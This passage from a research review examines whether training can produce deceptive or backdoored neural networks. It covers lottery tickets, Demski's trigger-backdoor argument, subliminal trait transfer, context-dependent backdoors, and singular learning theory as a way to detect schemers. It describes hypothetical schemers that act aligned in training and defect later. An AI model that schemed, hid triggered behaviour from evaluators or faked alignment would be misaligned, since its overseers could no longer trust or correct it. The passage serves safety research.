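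Malach and colleagues proved a version of this in 2020. As *LotteryCodec* (2025) summarizes the result, a random ReLU network can be pruned to approximate any target network, provided the random network is larger by a polynomial factor. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) greatly reduced the required size. The idea is that sums of random numbers can come close to almost any value. Suppose the target needs a connection of strength 0.37 and the random network has 20 weights that could contribute to it. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways to keep some and drop the rest, and one of those sums is probably very close to 0.37. Each additional random weight doubles the number of sums, so high precision requires few extra weights.

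The theorem covers any target of the right size, whether it is a good classifier, a bad one or a program that plays checkers. But finding the right mask is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### Wentworth's tangent space

Wentworth, in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* (2021), doubted that an untrained network contains anything like a dog detector for SGD to find. A mask can pick out a subnetwork that recognizes dogs, but none of its units respond to dogs while the rest of the network feeds into them, so nothing would lead SGD to strengthen them. Wentworth suggested imagining a network in which every pair of units has many connections, with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Deleting connections could turn it into any circuit with the same number of units, yet it seems wrong to say that the original network had anything useful in it, because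 choosing which connections to delete takes the place of training.

He proposed a different set of tickets, namely the functions that a network can reach through small changes to its starting weights. For a small change Δθ,

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \Delta\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

The functions on the right, for all choices of Δθ, make up the parameter tangent space. For example, take a toy network with one weight that computes sin(*wx*) and starts at *w* = 1. Its tangent space consists of sin(*x*) plus any multiple of *x* cos(*x*). It doesn't contain sin(2*x*), even though the network can compute it when *w* is 2.

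Wentworth expected SGD to stay near this space because the weights of very large networks move only slightly during training. On his account, SGD discards the tickets that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found when they compared SGD with random sampling. A commenter on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* objects that the linear approximation performs substantially worse than real training, even in ordinary simple networks. If the approximation leaves out much of what real networks learn, it can't include all the tickets.

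### A second training regime

Demski's argument in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* concerns a network that developers train by some regime T.

1. A clever enough person could design another regime, T′, that produces nearly the same behavior on T's data and harmful behavior on some other inputs.
2. By lottery ticket reasoning, the ticket that makes T′ work is already in the network when training on T begins.
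3. Training on T doesn't reject this ticket, because it performs well on T. There may therefore be a good chance that T produces a network that behaves as if T′ had trained it.

For instance, T might consist of pictures of blue squares and red triangles with correct labels. T′ would add pictures with a small yellow dot in the corner and give those the wrong labels. Both regimes produce a network that sorts ordinary squares and triangles correctly, but only T′ is designed to make the network mislabel pictures with the dot.

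Demski first devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because he found the conclusion silly. He later became less sure that the conclusion was silly. Whether the argument works depends on which version of the hypothesis one accepts.

| Version | What the untrained network contains | How SGD treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Original hypothesis | A sparse part that can learn the task | No claim |
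| Frankle and Carbin's conjecture | The same | SGD finds and trains well-initialized parts |
| Strong hypothesis | A sparse part that does the task once the rest is gone | No claim |
| Tangent-space version | Functions within reach of small weight changes | SGD picks one that fits the data, roughly at random |

The first step does not depend on any of these versions. Attackers can already create such regimes by poisoning training data to install a backdoor, which is bad behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

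Under the original hypothesis, the second step is true only in a weak sense. The network contains a part that T′ could train to misbehave, but that part needn't be harmful yet. A commenter on Demski's post compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could condition you to kill on hearing a code word and otherwise act exactly as you do now. You are the "ticket" for that behavior, but nobody has conditioned you, so you are not dangerous. Demski agreed that this reply fits the original hypothesis and would ease his concern, though he thought it fit the tangent-space version less well.

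On the strong hypothesis, the untrained network contains a part that would misbehave if someone removed everything around it. This sense of "contain" is so weak that even a rock contains deceptive agents, if one may describe the motion of its atoms as a mixture of countless computations and then ignore all but one.

The third step is a claim about SGD, so it needs either the conjecture or the tangent-space version. Even the tangent-space version is too weak for Demski's argument, because two solutions that fit the data equally well aren't necessarily equally likely. Suppose a linear model can fit T by changing its first weight by 1, and T′ also requires changing the second weight by 1. The change (1, 1) fits T as well as (1, 0) does, but gradient descent on T never moves the second weight and ends at (1, 0). In general, gradient descent on a linear model with squared error goes to the solution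 nearest its starting point. Because T′ adds examples to T, its nearest solution is at least as far away as T's. Training on T would produce the harmful behavior only if T's nearest solution happened to include it.

How often that happens depends on the random starting weights and on the architecture. The argument therefore has the same problem as the counting argument for scheming, because nobody knows how probable harmful solutions are.

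### Proposals that assume an innocent start

Demski was criticizing safety proposals that work like a proof by induction. They start from the assumption that a newly initialized network isn't deceptive and try to keep it that way during training. If the network stays within a good region, or "basin," small errors should correct themselves. Demski observed that most such proposals focus on training and include little about the starting point. If a big network acts as a large collection of hypotheses that learning sorts through, some may be deceptive from the outset, and a method that works only when there are no deceptive hypotheses would fail at the first step.

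A commenter on Demski's post replied that harmless tickets might outnumber the deceptive ones and so determine what the network does. Demski accepted this as a possible answer, provided the mathematics works out for the particular proposal.

Another commenter argued that a faint trace of deception wouldn't grow, because lying helps only when done reasonably well. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose deception requires three skills, each present at strength *s*, and its benefit is the product of their strengths, *s*<sup>3</sup>. The gradient on each skill is then *s*<sup>2</sup>. At *s* = 0.01, that gradient is a ten-thousandth of its value at full strength, so almost any competing use of the same weights would outweigh it.

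This doesn't rule out complicated circuits growing from weak beginnings. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* discusses the induction circuit, which language models use to continue repeated patterns. Each of its two components lowers the loss only if the other is present, yet training reliably builds both. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has suggested that random weights may already provide a rough version of one component, which gives SGD something to improve. But even a poor induction circuit predicts text slightly better than none, whereas a poor deceiver gains nothing over a model that just does the task. The reply therefore seems strong for the beginning of training and weaker later on, once a model has learned, for other reasons, to plan. Demski answered that training methods differ in how much deception they can tolerate, so the question needs a separate answer for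 each proposal.

### Does SGD pick winning tickets?

The original hypothesis has held up well in many settings, but the conjecture has not. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) tested whether a winning ticket is enough for a network to succeed. They trained small networks with four hidden units to imitate another network of the same size and kept the starting weights that led to success. Then they added a fifth unit with random weights. If a winning ticket were sufficient, the larger networks would always have succeeded, but they did so in only about 65% of runs. In a larger image classifier, they restored some pruned connections with weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first training step, and the ticket's accuracy fell.

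They also tested the idea that larger networks succeed because they hold more tickets. A layer of eight units contains 70 different sets of four. If each set failed 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all 70 would fail only about once in six million attempts. In the experiments, failures became rarer as networks grew, but far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts, because the subnetworks share units and affect one another. Martinelli and colleagues argue that size also helps because each added unit provides new directions in which the loss can fall, so a larger network can keep improving at a point where a smaller one would get stuck.

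These results weaken Demski's third step, since a ticket's presence at initialization doesn't determine what happens to it during training. They also weaken any argument that bigger models must be more dangerous because they contain more harmful subnetworks.

The word "initialization" also needs qualifying. Frankle and colleagues reported in 2020 that in larger networks, such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the procedure works only if the weights are reset to their values from an early point in training. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*, a review essay, puts that point at as little as 1.5% of the training steps, but at 20% for some architectures. This reset is now part of the standard method, as *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes it. For large networks, then, there is evidence that training can settle on a ticket early, but not that the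 ticket is there before training. A proposal that assumes a network starts without harmful circuits could still work, but it would have to act during those first steps.

Some evidence does suggest that the random weights themselves have structure. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) found that, in a toy setting, winning tickets begin close to the features they will represent. *Winning Tickets from Random Initialization* (Jain, Adnan and colleagues) reports that a mask from one random network generalizes poorly when applied to another, but that rearranging the mask to match the new network's units improves the result significantly.

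No one can yet use such structure to check an untrained network for harmful parts. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that winning tickets exist broadly but are very hard to identify before training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that the less compute-intensive methods for identifying them before training fail basic sanity checks.

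It seems doubtful that a language model has only one special ticket. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that pretrained models contain many sparse subnetworks that can learn tasks with checkable answers through reinforcement learning. Training a random subset of the weights reliably works if the subset is large enough. If many subsets can learn bad behavior equally easily, removing one harmful ticket wouldn't prevent another subset from learning the same behavior. The paper's results concern pretrained models, however, and untrained networks may be different.

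### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, seemed to give starting weights a much larger role. They had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists, and the student came to favor owls too. The trait didn't transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, one small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher if the two began with the same weights.

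The essay on subliminal learning and mode connectivity proposes that a teacher and student with the same starting weights share a winning ticket. On this account, training the trait into the teacher changes weights within the ticket, and training the student to imitate the teacher changes the same weights. The simplest of the several tests the essay suggests is to give the student entirely new starting weights and see whether the trait still transfers.

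In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small language models from the Pythia family, including some they retrained from different starting weights, and found that subliminal learning did not disappear. The table shows how many students favored the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and by how much these students typically exceeded their own controls.

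| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly helped, but they weren't necessary. In a second family, OLMo, shared training text mattered more. The median gain was 2.1 points when models shared only their starting weights and 3.4 points when they shared only their training text. Traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures and so can't have had the same ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of from its lists, pairs from the same model had no consistent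 advantage.

Several rival explanations don't involve lottery tickets. One is that a model's output layer can't adjust every token separately, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the about 5% to 8% of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone can carry much of the signal. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept the same frequencies but not the order, and this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia. In OLMo it preserved only 5% to 36%, so a single explanation may not cover all models.

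Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In their experiments, the transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be essential. The shared-ticket explanation might still account for part of the extra transfer between identical Pythia models, but subliminal learning no longer provides much support for it.

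### Backdoors without lottery tickets

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on context. They trained a student on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with the same instructions at the top of every prompt. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals when those instructions were present and in 12.9% when they were absent, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A developer who tested the student only without the instructions could easily have missed most of the change.

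That is roughly the pattern that T′ would produce, and it doesn't require a harmful circuit in the random weights, because training can create a conditional behavior. If every version of the lottery ticket hypothesis were false, Demski's argument would lose its second step, and proposals that assume an innocent start would be better supported. Their proponents would still need evidence that training keeps the network innocent, which good results on T's data couldn't provide.

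## Singular learning theory and the plan to monitor and steer training

Measurements taken during training might give some evidence of whether a network stays harmless. One such measurement comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. Some safety researchers hope to use it to detect when a network acquires important structure, perhaps including its values, and to choose training data that lead to better structure.

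### Why counting weights gives the wrong answer

Classical statistics usually assumes that different settings of a model's parameters make different predictions. A straight line drawn through scattered points works this way, since any change to its slope or height gives a different line. To compare models of this kind, statisticians often use the Bayesian information criterion, where a lower score is better:

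$$nL + \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

Here *L* is the average loss of the best fit, *n* is the number of examples, *d* is the number of parameters and log is the natural logarithm. The loss on one example is −log of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

For a network with a billion weights and a billion training examples, the penalty is about 10.4 per example. A model that picks each word fragment at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 has a loss of about 10.3 and needs no weights. The criterion would therefore rank random guessing above a billion-weight network that made perfect predictions.

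Penalizing a network for each of its weights fails because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a "dead" ReLU unit, whose input is always negative and whose output is therefore always zero. The weights leading out of that unit can take any value without changing the network's output, so it makes no sense to penalize the network for them.

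Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular. The name comes from points where the set of best settings has a corner or crosses itself. For example, if a model multiplies two weights together and the right answer is zero, either weight can be zero, so the best settings form two lines that cross.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces *d*/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, written λ. To find it for a particular solution, take the weight settings near that solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss, and see how their volume shrinks as ε gets smaller:

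$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The constant *c* doesn't affect λ, and some solutions also have a logarithmic factor. Models with one or two weights show how it works.

| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| *w*² | An interval of length 2ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | An interval of length 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> | 1/4 |
| 0 (the weight does nothing) | The whole range | 0 |
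| (*u* + *v*)² | A strip with area proportional to ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 1/2 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shortens the interval for *w*² by a factor of 100, but the interval for *w*⁴ by a factor of only 10. The last model has two weights but the same coefficient as a model with one weight, because raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount changes nothing. In an ordinary model with *d* parameters, every direction behaves like *w*², so λ is *d*/2 and the old criterion is correct.

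The coefficient measures how fast a region shrinks, not how wide it is. A loss of 100*w*² gives an interval one-tenth as long as *w*² does, but λ is 1/2 for both. This makes λ less arbitrary than width. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recounts a proof by Lau and colleagues that the local coefficient (the coefficient at one particular solution) stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates.

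Halving the tolerance around the best loss divides the volume of weights whose loss falls within it by 2<sup>λ</sup>, so λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that meet the stricter tolerance.

### Free energy and the error on new examples

Suppose a learner follows Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with a prior φ over weight settings and, after *n* examples, multiplies the probability of each setting by *e*<sup>−*nL*(*w*)</sup>. The total that remains in a region of weight space determines how probable the region is. Its negative logarithm is the region's free energy, a term from physics, and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. To leading order, Watanabe showed that

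$$F = -\log\int e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL(w^*) + \lambda\log n$$

where *w*<sup>*</sup> is the best solution in the region.

The second term comes from the shrinking volume. A setting whose loss is ε above the best is weighted by *e*<sup>−*n*ε</sup> relative to the best, so only settings whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the best contribute much. Their volume is roughly (1/*n*)<sup>λ</sup>, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log *n*. For example, if the loss is *w*², the integral of *e*<sup>−*nw*²</sup> is √(π/*n*), whose negative logarithm is ½ log *n* plus a constant.

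The same formula predicts how well the learner does on new examples from the same distribution. Its expected loss on the next example is the expected increase in free energy when that example is added. The second term grows by λ log(*n* + 1) − λ log *n*, or about λ/*n*, so this loss is about λ/*n* above the best the learner could achieve. With a billion weights and a billion examples, an ordinary model would have an excess loss of about 0.5. If redundancy brought λ down to ten million, the excess would be about 0.01. A huge network can therefore do well on new data if λ is low enough, which the old criterion couldn't explain.

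### When a more complex solution takes over

The two terms grow at different rates, so the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A and a coefficient 50 higher. B overtakes A when

$$0.001\,n = 50\log n$$

which happens at about 670,000 examples.

| Examples | B's gain from lower loss | B's penalty for complexity | More probable |
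|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | A |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | B |

The change is quite sudden. Near the crossing point, every 1,080 or so additional examples multiply the odds in B's favor by *e*, so the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B in only about 10,000 examples. Researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

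The intended rule overtook the shortcut in the earlier two-part code for much the same reason. But a rule there had a fixed length, while the penalty here keeps growing slowly, because the learner must specify the weights more precisely as the amount of data grows.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment by letting A be a simple but misaligned solution and B a complicated but aligned one. Even if the training data describe the intended behavior perfectly, so that only B has the lowest possible loss, a learner with too few examples will favor A. They suggest that thousands of pages of rules for an AI system's conduct may allow such simplifications. They also worry that developers who prune or compress a finished model, trading accuracy for simplicity, could make the problem worse.

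### Two solutions with the same loss

A schemer and an honest model that give the same answers in training have the same loss. To leading order, the one with the lower learning coefficient is therefore favored at every sample size, and its lead grows with more data. If its coefficient is lower by 2, the odds in its favor are proportional to *n*², where *n* is the number of training examples, so going from 1,000 examples to a million multiplies the odds by a million.

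The odds between two regions of weight space can change as data arrive because most settings in each region compute their rule only approximately. As the data rule out the less accurate settings, the region with the higher coefficient shrinks faster. This is consistent with the earlier calculation using Bayes' rule, where the odds for the color rule over the shape rule stayed at nine to one however much data arrived, because that calculation compared two exact rules.

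However, the constants that the formula leaves out can still matter after many examples. Suppose one model has a coefficient 50 higher than another's, but its region starts out *e*<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>434</sup>, times as large. The model with the lower coefficient would need about 485 million examples to overcome this difference. A factor of 10<sup>434</sup> is tiny compared with the volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for even a small language model.

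Nobody knows whether schemers or honest models have lower coefficients. Hubinger's comparison of program lengths has the same gap, but researchers can at least try to estimate the coefficient in a real network.

The coefficient λ may still miss a schemer's defection, which is the behavior that matters most. If some weights affect only what the model does after it sees a chance to defect, and no such chance occurs in the data, then changing those weights doesn't change the loss and they add nothing to λ. The coefficient would still reflect the reasoning that leads the model to pretend to be aligned, because that reasoning runs during training.

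### From measuring structure to steering it

Hoogland and his colleagues build a safety program on this theory. Their central hypothesis is that the shape of the loss around a network's weights reflects the algorithms the network has learned. If so, a change in that shape can indicate that the network is acquiring a new internal structure. Developmental interpretability tries to understand a network by following these changes through training, instead of only analyzing the trained network. Hoogland compares it to embryology, where biologists can explain many final cell types by following a much smaller number of branching points.

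Researchers could then use the measurements to tell apart models that behave identically in training. Hoogland gives the classic case of a deceptive model and an aligned one. Researchers could also work backward from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call these two tasks learning to read and learning to write. They argue that most alignment methods already work by changing the training data, but that researchers don't understand well how the data shape what the model learns.

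The program now has substantial funding. Researchers from Timaeus, which pioneered it, and members of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) founded a nonprofit called Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution has a base of $108 million, with the rest conditional on hiring and computing needs. The founders expect the theory to supply only part of a solution, writing that developers might learn from it when to intervene in training but not what behavior to aim for. UK AISI also suggests tracking the loss and local coefficients to map the phases of training.

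### Estimating the coefficient

No one can calculate the volume around a large network's weights directly, so researchers sample it. They start from the trained weights and take many small steps that combine the gradient with random noise, while a gentle pull keeps the weights near where they began. The estimate depends on how much higher the loss is, on average, at the places the sampler visits:

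$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average loss nearby} - L(w^*)\right)$$

The setting β controls how strongly the sampler favors low loss. Ignoring the pull, a single weight with loss *w*² has an average loss of 1/(2*n*β), so the estimate is 1/2. With loss *w*⁴, the estimate is 1/4, which is the correct value.

The method is harder to check on realistic networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on networks with a known exact formula for the local learning coefficient. For networks with just three layers, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds at some solutions that an earlier formula didn't directly cover. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates the coefficient of transformers with a sampler that adapts its step sizes, but the true value is unknown, so the estimate can't be checked against it.

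### Stages in small transformers

Most of the evidence that training happens in stages comes from small models. In one case, researchers trained a language model with 3 million weights, two layers and eight attention heads per layer for 50,000 steps on part of a large text collection. Small transformers like this one first learn which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and then the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. Estimates of the coefficient change as the model moves through these stages.

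A rising coefficient is not very surprising when a model is visibly improving. In 2023, the mathematician Daniel Murfet used the free energy formula to make a more interesting prediction, that there should be stages where the loss stays about level while the coefficient falls. He later reported one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression, all of which someone watching only the loss would miss.

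Some evidence also supports the phase change itself. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their prompts. SGD first moved toward a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then settled on one that memorized the training tasks and had a higher coefficient. The theory predicts this if more training steps act like more data. The result also goes against the usual hope that more training makes a model more general.

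All these stages concern skills. No experiment has yet shown that a model's values form in a stage of their own. Values might form gradually, or in many small pieces that no measurement of the whole network would detect.

### Choosing between two rules that fit

In the most relevant steering experiment, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, such as `(()())`. They left out sequences such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't correctly nested. A model could therefore fit every training example by learning the intended rule or by just checking that the two counts were equal, and only the omitted sequences would show which rule it had learned.

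They used susceptibilities to find data that would favor one rule. A susceptibility estimates how much some property of the model would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. It is computed from the same sampling as the coefficient. If nearby weight settings that do better on an example also tend to do better on some test, making that example count more should improve the test result.

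The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 models and found two useful kinds of sequences. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" ones have an extra pair of either kind and spend more of their length with too many closing parentheses than with too many opening ones. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them gives no direct information about which rule is right. The table shows how 100 new models trained on each dataset did on the omitted sequences, where a model that counts scores near 0% and one that checks nesting scores near 100%.

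| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" sequences added | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" sequences added | 49.7% |

The first addition worked as planned. It raised the coefficient of the nesting models while barely changing that of the counting models, and all 100 new models learned to count. The second shifted the results in the intended direction, but Wang and Murfet had expected it to do so by raising the coefficient of the counting models. It instead lowered the coefficients of both kinds, especially the nesting models.

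This result means that developers may be able to influence which rule a network learns even when they have no example that separates the rules. But to choose the data, Wang and Murfet needed models that had already learned each rule and a test to tell those models apart. For scheming, developers don't have known schemers and honest models that perform equally well, and a schemer might behave like an honest model on the test.

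Wang and Murfet also varied the weight given to text with repeated patterns when training the 3-million-parameter language model. When they gave that text no weight, the induction circuit almost never formed. At four times the normal weight, it formed earlier, and models often had three induction heads instead of one or two. This is a useful check on the method, although one would expect a model to learn less about repetition when repetitive text doesn't count in training.

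### Models with billions of weights

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) turned to a practical problem with reward models, which score responses so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models often prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 as a reward model and estimated the effect of each of the 74,508 training comparisons. They then retrained the model after changing how much each comparison counted.

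| How style relates to the better answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer or shorter answer is better | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Longer or more formatted answer is better | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model relied less on style but didn't become a better judge overall. As a side effect, its accuracy at preferring the better answer to a refusal fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless requests where the better answer was also the longer one. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed this by experiment. Such tracing is an advantage of a method that assigns a weight to each comparison. The weights they computed also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

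This success doesn't depend much on singular learning theory. The researchers used the model's losses on a benchmark to decide how to steer, and didn't use the coefficient. The same benchmark was both the target and the main test. A different method, which suppresses formatting features inside the model, improved another reward model by 13.2 points on the hardest comparisons, close to the 14.2-point gain here.

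Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested the theory more directly in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 published checkpoints. They first removed or altered parts of the model and observed the effect, which let them identify 26 components that it uses to match brackets. They then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 of its components. They cite coefficient estimates for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights, but note that nobody had checked estimates at this scale against a mechanism identified in some other way.

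The standard sampler did not stay local: it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the result reflected only the pull. When Ji and colleagues kept the weights within a region where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature described the loss almost perfectly. Everything beyond curvature typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, so the flat *w*⁴ directions that distinguish the theory from older methods contributed almost nothing.

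The geometry did have some relation to what components do. At the end of training, ranking components by their coefficient estimates gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.50, when the component's effect was replaced with that of the typical component, so most of the relation was a trend across the whole model.

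Surprisingly, estimates from the sampler that moved too far from the solution tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, unlike any of the local measurements. That sampler may be detecting something useful, but the theory of what happens very close to a solution can't explain why.

### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the large comparison of SGD with random sampling, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. The theory implies that a Bayesian learner favors solutions with low coefficients, but in his view it doesn't explain why those solutions should be the ones that describe the world well.

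Skalse makes the point with a 15-parameter model that computes polynomials. It meets all of the theory's conditions, but he chose how parameters map to polynomials so that a low learning coefficient doesn't correspond to intuitive simplicity. An even smaller model shows the same problem. Suppose the loss is *w*² near one solution and *w*⁴ near another, and that the first solution computes the shape rule and the second the color rule. The theory favors the color rule. If an engineer swaps the rules but keeps the losses the same, it favors the shape rule. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the engineer can't use it to determine which rule will work when the colors change.

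Murfet replied in the discussion by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalize at all. He thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from some open technical issues. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, do well on natural data. He agreed that the theory was far from answering this, and that some popular accounts had led readers to think it explained more than it did. But he maintained that it made progress by reducing the question to why networks have low loss and low coefficients on natural data. He thought the theory was mainly valuable for studying phase changes and emerging structure.

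Skalse accepted that this reduction was useful but thought studying the parameter-function map directly was more promising. He called his own polynomial example pathological and expected low coefficients to correlate with simplicity in real networks. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested plainly stating the difference between what people want from the theory and what it currently provides. By the end, the two sides agreed on nearly all the mathematics.

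Skalse's point means that a low coefficient is not enough to conclude that a solution is aligned or will behave well in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't make this mistake, since their main example is a misaligned solution with a low coefficient.

### Vaintrob's objection to the limit

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob questions whether the formula applies to real networks even if they learn like Bayesians. The theorem describes a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity. With many weights and a realistic amount of data, the formula's error could be enormous. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to make the formula reliable grows exponentially with the number of weights.

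The theorem also needs the flat directions to be exactly flat. For example, in the loss *w*⁴ + 0.000001*w*², the second term is negligible unless *w* is smaller than about a thousandth, but it dominates when *w* is small enough, so the true coefficient is 1/2. A learner would need around a trillion examples for this to affect its behavior. With a million, it would behave as though the coefficient were 1/4. Real networks have many small imperfections like this, so the theorem's answer may hold only for amounts of data that no one will ever have.

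Vaintrob offers two cases where he thinks the formula fails. One is networks that learn addition on a clock face, where a method from physics predicts the free energy well by treating the units as random draws from a shared distribution. The leading term depends on a fixed amount of freedom per unit and isn't a rational number, whereas the learning coefficient must be rational.

The other case is approximating a large matrix from a real network with a product of two smaller ones. The formula works if the matrix has a few large components and the rest are exactly zero. In practice, the components often shrink gradually, with the *i*th component's size roughly proportional to *i*<sup>−0.4</sup>. The thousandth is about 6% as large as the first and only 0.04% larger than the next, so no clear cutoff separates large components from small ones. Vaintrob finds that treating the small ones as zero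 gives the wrong free energy at every amount of data he considers relevant.

The measurements in Pythia-1B fit this criticism well. When Ji and colleagues increased the setting that stands in for the number of examples, the curvature-based estimate kept growing instead of settling at a fixed coefficient. This happened because the directions ranged continuously from steep to flat. The estimate still describes the network at a chosen scale, but there may be no single λ to use in the formula for a phase change.

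Even so, Vaintrob is enthusiastic about many of the experiments, including some of his own. He sees them as borrowing from the physics of heat, in which physicists can measure how a system responds to a small disturbance without knowing its exact microscopic structure. On this view, the coefficient estimate and the susceptibilities can be informative even in networks where Watanabe's limit is useless.

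### If SGD doesn't follow the Bayesian odds

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner. Researchers have compared SGD with Bayesian sampling in small networks, with mixed results, and Wang and Murfet describe the link between the two as a hypothesis. Hoogland responds by deriving predictions from the Bayesian theory and testing them on networks trained with SGD. The parentheses experiment is a fairly strong test of this kind, since changes in the coefficient preceded the predicted change in what SGD learned. But a sequence that makes a rule harder to represent may also make that rule harder for gradient steps to find, so other accounts of training could predict the same result.

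Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. The formula assumes independent examples from a fixed source, but a model in reinforcement learning produces much of its own data through its actions.

If the theory is wrong about SGD, there would be no reason to expect a switch from solution A to solution B at 670,000 examples, or after any particular number of training steps. A lower coefficient would also be no reason to expect an honest model rather than a schemer, or the reverse. The argument that too little data favors a simplified, misaligned solution would need other support, such as the experiments on shortcuts.

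The measurements would be less affected, because they describe the weights SGD reached, however it got there. A sudden change in the estimate would still be a reason to examine a checkpoint more closely, especially if the loss had stayed level. Developers could also still use susceptibilities to choose data, then retrain and check whether the model improved, as they did with the reward model. But they couldn't skip that check, and they don't yet have one for a hidden goal.

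## Whether the course of training decides the outcome

Singular learning theory and most arguments from simplicity assign probabilities to finished models. They imply that what SGD does in its first thousand steps hardly affects the final model. Plans to give a model good values early in training depend on the opposite assumption, that what a network learns first will persist.

### High and low path dependence

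*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly change how the final model generalizes, and circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular tasks) that form early survive to the end. When it is low, similar training runs produce much the same model, and later training often replaces early circuits with better ones.

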